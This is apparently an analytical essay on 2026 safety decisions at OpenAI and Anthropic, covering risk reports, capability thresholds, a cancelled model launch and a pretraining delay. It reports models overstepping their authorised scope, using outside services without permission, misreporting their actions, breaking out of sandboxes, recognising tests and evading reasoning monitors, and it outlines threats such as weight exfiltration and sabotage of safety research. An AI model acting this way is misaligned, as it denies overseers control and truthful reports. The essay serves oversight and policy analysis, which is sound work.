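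The institute qualified its result because Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and the institute didn't yet know whether this affected Astra's actions. A model that attacks only when it correctly believes its environment is simulated would be less dangerous than these figures suggest. But in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. In tests of unprompted behaviour, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

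The institute's other tests concerned monitoring. Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing down any reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra succeeded half the time on problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, versus 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra's figure may be inflated if it had seen some of the problems before. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, versus 48% for Sol.

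From this, the institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could actually do so. It also made no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall.

These findings show that OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra's capabilities differently from uncertainty about its behaviour, though they do not prove that it should have withheld the model. In August it could not rule out a dangerous capability, so it assumed that Astra had it. In September neither its own tests nor the institute's could rule out harmful behaviour in realistic settings, but OpenAI released the model with monitoring. Assuming harmful behaviour whenever tests cannot rule it out would be a very demanding standard, since no set of tests can exclude every failure. However, a further delay would have given the institute time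 to finish its follow-up experiments.

### September: GPT-6.1 Astra is cancelled

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was meant to handle more complex work without human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed it had abandoned the launch, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

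The problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model had used outside tools and services without seeking permission and had not always been truthful about its actions.

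These faults are especially serious together. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can often correct it. If the agent also conceals what it did, the user may not discover the problem until much later, if ever.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar". She said OpenAI also wanted development inside the company to be safe, but called the bar for shipping a model to users "extremely high". So cancelling the release didn't necessarily stop OpenAI's own staff from using the model.

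OpenAI reportedly turned to improving the safety of future models rather than strengthening GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards and testing it again, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra. This avoids some of the danger of testing a model until it passes, because the next candidate is a different model. But the same danger arises if the company trains successive versions against the same tests and releases the first one that does well.

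### Did a written threshold require the cancellation?

Published capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a model could become more deceptive or more likely to exceed its instructions without getting closer to any of them.

The framework could still have mattered indirectly. A model with Critical cyber capability needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, and OpenAI had said these included a "very high standard for alignment". GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at least as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI didn't confirm this in Reuters' report. If so, worse behaviour would have weakened the argument that its safeguards were sufficient. There is no published numerical threshold for "sufficient", so someone still had to judge whether the model's behaviour had worsened too much.

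OpenAI may also have internal limits. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it introduced alignment tests that can block a model from wider use by its own staff. It described these tests in the system card but didn't give a pass mark. Jain's "bar" could refer to a similar rule for public release, or to the judgement of the people involved. In the remarks Reuters quoted, she mentioned neither the framework nor a numerical limit.

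OpenAI most likely withheld the model because of a judgement outside its cyber and biology thresholds. That judgement seems to have been a good one. A company that followed only its published thresholds could have released the model, since nothing suggests that the model had reached a new one. But nobody outside the company can predict such a judgement or check that the company applies it consistently. Less cautious leaders could have applied a slightly less strict standard to the same results.

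Outside experts welcomed the decision but noted how little OpenAI had explained. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the company had not publicly defined what counts as staying within scope and authorisation, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the available information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

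Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue". The improvement has to hold in situations the developer did not train for. OpenAI had tried to check this with GPT-6 Astra by building some of its tests after training was complete.

### November: GPT-6.2 Astra is released

About seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This suggests that OpenAI had dealt with at least part of the problem that kept it from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

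On two tests, however, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that it said substantially reduced these omissions.

This makes the September decision harder to interpret. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users, but then released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one aspect of that reporting. So OpenAI's standard for release can't simply be that a new model must match or beat the last one on every test.

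The different outcomes have reasonable explanations. Failing to mention a missing file may be less serious than giving a false account of one's actions. GPT-6.1 Astra had also become worse at staying within its authority, while GPT-6.2 Astra improved in the workplace tests. And OpenAI had found a way to reduce the omissions. But the reports of the September cancellation gave no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held the two models to the same standard.

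Like a filter, the Codex instructions leave the model itself unchanged. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra standard instructions meant to prevent deception in its own products, and it ran the deception tests without them to see how the model behaved by itself. Such instructions are quick and easy to add, but a business that uses the model in its own software may not have them.

Monitoring also seems to have become harder again. According to the system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In September OpenAI had promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not say where that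 limit was, so outsiders cannot judge from the promise whether GPT-6.2 Astra came close to it.

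## Anthropic: acting on what cannot be ruled out, and recording confidence in Risk Reports

In August 2026 OpenAI assumed that Astra had a dangerous capability because it could not rule one out, although its framework did not explicitly require that assumption. Anthropic had adopted an explicit requirement to make such assumptions in October 2024. It first applied the requirement in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them.

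### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model it released before Opus 4 had the baseline safeguards, ASL-2. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said these safeguards should withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government.

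Under ASL-3, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations) block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic was most worried about "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that get accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a field. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking.

In Opus 4's system card, Anthropic described a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had help from Opus 4 scored 63%. Writing a good plan is much easier than building a working weapon, so the trial didn't prove that Opus 4 could "significantly help" someone with basic technical training, which was the threshold for ASL-3. But the model's help had raised scores two and a half times, which made it hard to argue that the model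 was safely below that threshold. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

That was enough under the policy, which required Anthropic to apply the stricter standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. From October 2024, Anthropic therefore had to make an affirmative case that a model was safe enough for the ordinary safeguards, whereas a simpler rule would have kept those safeguards in place until a test showed that the model was dangerous.

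The difference matters most when tests are poor. Under the simpler rule, a developer whose weak tests detect no danger adds no safeguards. Anthropic's rule requires safeguards in that case because weak tests can't rule out the danger, so the developer has a reason to test better.

The rule is practical only if the safeguards are ready when the doubt arises. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing ASL-3 safeguards even though its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Without that preparation, it might have had to delay Opus 4 until the safeguards were ready.

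Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first had to meet it. A policy update that took effect on 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to cover. The company argued that the weapons risk came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That view is reasonable for this threat, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic made the change because of the threat or because of the deadline.

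### The cost of acting on doubt

If Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, Anthropic used computing power and staff time on unnecessary filters, and the model probably refused to answer some biologists' legitimate questions. These harms may be minor compared with a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic, but they grow as the company applies the same precaution to more models and subjects.

A cannot-rule-out finding also gives little information about the size of the risk. A company could reach the same finding for a model that would give terrorists substantial help and for a harmless model that testers couldn't examine closely enough. Once a company has recorded the finding for one model, it will probably record it for every more capable successor, so readers can't use the finding to tell whether the risk is growing.

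Activating a standard doesn't guarantee that its safeguards run everywhere, either. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users, so the gap was less dangerous than a similar one in the public chatbot would have been. But it lasted eleven months and was still open when Anthropic published a full assessment of its risks in February 2026.

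### What replaced the promise to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and that the promise lasted about two and a half years. The promise was still part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do.

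| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
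| Potential for sabotage by AI systems with extensive access and some independence | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Argue strongly that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and get outside review | Argue strongly that even state-backed users and malicious insiders won't gain significant help, and that models are unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own |

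The recommendations in the last column still place the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following them unilaterally because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

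Some if-then commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
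- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic wrote the new policy to prepare for a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, but the policy does not commit it to a delay in that situation. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. It says it will use separate documents to address laws that require more than the policy does.

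The argument for the change is serious. A company's promise to stop even if others continue does little good if the company would abandon it under pressure, and an honest plan may be more useful to the public than an unrealistic pledge. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of fixed safeguards for future models. Each report must describe the company's models, threats and safeguards, estimate the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined the models the company had deployed by that summer.

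Anthropic's specialists write the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. They also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board.

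The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if a major reason for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because other companies' models already impose much of it. In that case, Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. But a chief executive could avoid the extra approval by describing this argument as a minor consideration.

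At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. At Meta, the recipients of complaints about its framework include officers whom the complaints may concern.

Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers get a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, conclusions and redactions.

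External review gives the public the opinion of someone who has seen the hidden evidence and doesn't work for Anthropic. It doesn't give the reviewer a say in the decision. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, by which time the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

The first review of the August 2026 report's misalignment section shows how limited such a check can be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, more than two months after the report. The reviewers expected the terms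 to be different for future reviews.

### The argument in the August 2026 report

The August report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models and activities up to 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, poison its successors' training data, or copy its own weights to computers outside the company. Anthropic also considered eight ways in an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed.

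Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims. Five are estimates of the danger from three kinds of misalignment: misalignment that staff already know about, unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour across many situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations (context-dependent).

| Kind of misalignment | The danger itself | Chance that safeguards prevent catastrophe |
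|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The two columns work together much as pre-mitigation and post-mitigation assessments do. Anthropic has only moderate confidence that it could stop a pervasively misaligned model, so its case there relies mainly on such a model being very unlikely to exist. For known misalignment, which has certainly occurred, the case relies instead on the misalignment being fairly harmless and on the safeguards.

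The most important supporting claim is Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and control them. If a model could hide bad behaviour, staff couldn't be reassured by seeing none. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

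Six months earlier, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put more emphasis on prior expectations, including experience with earlier models, and made them the subject of its first claim. Those expectations are still part of the case, but they now come under Claim 3.

### How weaker claims combine

In Claim 3, Anthropic combines four weaker judgments to conclude that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It considers the problem "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it tried to train misaligned models. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that training the current models produced the problem, and "unlikely" that the problem exists given its alignment assessment.

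That reasoning can be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts from even odds of severe misalignment. Each "unlikely" piece of evidence alone would lower the chance to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" piece to 35%. If all four pieces are independent, together they lower it to about 1.8%.

But they aren't independent, because the earlier models and the alignment assessment are reassuring only if Claim 1 is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that all four pieces of evidence are worthless if it is. The chance of severe misalignment is then about 6.6%, nearly four times as high. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model can hide what it is doing, so a fifth piece of evidence with the same weakness would hardly help.

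Claims about safeguards can combine in the opposite direction, making the conclusion less certain than each claim. For harm that Anthropic could still reverse, its case for Claim 5 has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic monitors, staff would probably notice at least one, and they would probably prevent the harm. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. To be 80% confident in the conclusion, Anthropic would need nearly 95% confidence in each step.

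The summer's incidents are relevant to the third of those steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests, because an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A wider search of 481 million found no other case as serious.

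A letter from the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents happened in tests built by a partner, and monitoring of staff's everyday use may be much better. But nobody at Anthropic noticed these harmful actions for months, and evidence of this kind is more useful than further argument for assessing a chain of probable steps.

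Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misaligned AI, has questioned a different step in the argument. Anthropic argued in April that its alignment assessment would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in its Mythos Preview model. Redwood Research examined how reliable such an assessment is, a question that applies equally to the last support for Claim 3.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its assessment. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They may be aware of being tested more often than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first limitation would undermine Claim 1, and with it much of the evidence for the other claims. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may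 catch errors in the reasoning but adds little independent assurance that Claude is safe.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Its earlier ratings had all been "very low", though several came with a qualification:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
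| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

The risk could evidently rise more than once without changing the grade. In April Anthropic said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards "to keep risks low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 again recorded an increase within "very low". Anthropic (2026) originally described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, and on 25 June corrected this to "very low" to match the body. Seven weeks later, the main news in the Risk Report was the opposite change, from "very low" to "low".

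A risk grade can reflect both the size of a risk and the company's confidence in its estimate. In August, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious "low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents. Raising the grade for that reason adds a safety margin, but a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the model has become more dangerous or the company has become less sure.

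Words can serve as a risk acceptance criterion if the criterion uses the same scale as the risk ratings and everyone knows what each word covers. For instance, a company could promise to withdraw any model whose risk it rates above "low". Anthropic's policy sets no such limit. It requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, so a higher rating calls for a better justification but doesn't by itself require the company to withhold or withdraw the model.

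Even a fixed limit would be of little use if its wording covered too wide a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its terms, uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. The term therefore covers both 9% and 0.01%, a difference that matters greatly for a catastrophe that could kill millions. Numbers would be uncertain too, but readers could see how large a risk the company was prepared to accept and whether it accepted a larger one the next time.

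### Unreleased models and the review before internal use

The August report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic rates slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, then its most advanced released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. If Anthropic evaluated models only when it planned to release them, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

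Anthropic argues in Claim 5 that its own use of a model is more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe through misalignment. Inside the company, a model may work on safety research, on training its successors and on the tests used to evaluate them. Benzinga reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. The decision to let staff use a model may therefore matter more for this threat than the decision to sell it.

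That is why the misalignment section describes a review process before internal deployment. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions. The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic decided to deploy any covered model internally since the previous report, and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This record is useful, and Meta promises the public nothing as detailed about internal use, but the public learns of the decision only after the model has been in use.

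A Risk Report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports. A model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this test. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already discussed, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis of the model. A slow assessment therefore delays disclosure.

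Axios reported that Anthropic also said it was less confident about Model 2, the newest model, than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A model that scores close to the maximum on every test could be slightly or vastly better than its predecessor. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but credited the company for publishing problems it didn't have to reveal.

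### Changes to the thresholds

Between the February and August reports, Anthropic revised two of the four thresholds in its policy. In May it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when with only the AI of 2023 the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI similarly uses a fixed baseline of 2021.

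The threshold for automated research changed in April and again in July. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing and better methods combined, a doubled year must bring an 81-fold gain.

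In July Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI keeps it at the old speed, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady rate may simply continue. But a company that depends on AI for half its research speed has already handed much of its research over to AI, even if progress is no faster than before.

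Anthropic had good reasons to clarify a threshold that it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it did so while its models were getting closer to that threshold. In the August report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. Crossing the threshold would make a model "highly capable", which can trigger compulsory outside review and the commitments to delay.

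Anthropic has also changed the burden of proof. It now considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, doubt alone would have been enough. In November, METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. Under the old rule, a company would have had to decide whether that judgment put the model far enough below the threshold.

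### When the model suspects a test

Much of the argument that a model is not misaligned depends on how it behaves in tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition using tools that read the model's internal activity. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

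The UK AI Security Institute used a different measure and found a much higher figure. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the two results don't conflict.

Such awareness could lead testers to underestimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.57% of them, a little over half the true rate. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.04%, one twenty-fifth of the true rate.

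The real effect could be anywhere between nothing and that extreme, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic wants Claude to do this, but cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour in either direction. OpenAI at least compared Astra with an earlier model on tasks where neither showed awareness of being tested. That helps, but it may leave out the scenarios that matter most, those with the strongest temptation, because a model may be most likely to recognise them as tests.

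Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one of the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 was working in a real environment. It recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if the environment was real, but Anthropic told Congress that the model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Bad behaviour by such a model in an obviously artificial test is therefore a warning, because the model may also mistake a real situation for a test.

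The August report came too early to take account of the most relevant evidence of this kind. On 4 August, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic published its Risk Report ten days later, before reviewing the transcripts of those runs. Its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October.

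Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again rated the risk from misalignment as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic treated this rating as an update to its existing assessment, so the new rating also inherits weaknesses in the old argument. Test results supported the rating. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicion that it was being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

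A fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to dismiss, and awareness of being watched would have to be much more common and much more influential than in Mythos 5 to explain all of it. But the same improvement would be stronger evidence if the model couldn't tell it was being watched. In August, Anthropic reasoned that greater uncertainty justified a higher grade even when the argument still held. In November, it had better results and a new reason to doubt them, but left the grade unchanged.

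Anthropic released the model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Those safeguards limit what people can do with the model but do much less to limit what it might do unprompted. Three weeks after the release, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model, partly to improve alignment.

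## Anthropic's delay of November 2026: decisions before training and internal use

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the training delay and several related measures on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. Most of the decisions at Meta and OpenAI concerned existing models, while Amodei's measures also covered a model that Anthropic had not started to train and the first two weeks after it trains each later model.

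### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed this by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before further training turns it into a useful assistant. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company now required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had reached. Amodei said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment.

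Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models for a different reason than it delayed training. It had found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it thinks more capable models need, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Some news reports treated the pause and the delay as one, but the six weeks apply only to training, and the release pause has no fixed length.

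The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

| Measure | What triggers it | What ends it | Who judges | When Anthropic set the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Security and alignment were not good enough for the next generation | Enough progress by January; otherwise Anthropic may extend it | Anthropic | For this occasion |
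| Pause on general release | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers | Anthropic | Apparently for this occasion |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Anthropic decides which models count | In advance, for future models |

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of an unnamed frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company reviews models before internal deployment to make this kind of decision.

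Anthropic's written policy doesn't seem to have required the training delay. Its firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing and mostly concern models that could automate research. Amodei instead described a recent decision to adopt a higher standard. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time.

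Until then, outsiders will find it hard to judge a restart in January. Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", a standard that only the company can apply. The announcement could look the same whether Anthropic restarted because its security had become good enough or because a rival had released a better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

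A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay slowed Anthropic down at all, since a company that had just finished pretraining one group of models might spend the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure offers some protection against a false statement, but less against a true statement about a pause that came at a convenient time.

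### Why a check at release comes too late

Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the model is only partly trained. Good security takes time to build, so a developer that starts on it only after tests show that a model is dangerous has already been storing that model behind weaker defences. This is the best argument for deciding before training, and Amodei gave weight security as one of the two main reasons for the delay.

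Internal agents can also cause harm before release. The breaches of summer 2026 happened during testing, and Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta had escaped internal test environments too. Even a careful release review can't prevent incidents that happen before it.

AI research raises a further problem, because a company can benefit from a model it never sells. If staff use a new model for two months to design better training methods and then decide it is too dangerous to release, the company still has those methods, which will make the next model more capable. At the extreme, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He wants legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable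 model to improve later ones. It would also require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

These earlier decisions need different evidence, because before training a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. It can, however, examine its own readiness, including whether its security would stop a capable thief and whether its monitoring caught the last model's bad behaviour. Anthropic's November decision was mostly about this kind of readiness. A company that decides this way may delay a model that would have been harmless, or approve one that turns out far more capable than expected, so it still has to test the model later.

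Testers have a model to work with before internal use, but often only briefly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published about three weeks before Amodei's essay, proposes guaranteeing them a minimum period. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

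Anthropic's wait is looser in two ways. It restricts only capabilities research, so staff may use the new model for other work. That includes safety research, which a misaligned model could deliberately do badly. Outsiders also have no fingerprint to confirm when the 14 days began. The wait ends after 14 days whatever the tests find, though Anthropic could still restrict the model for other reasons.

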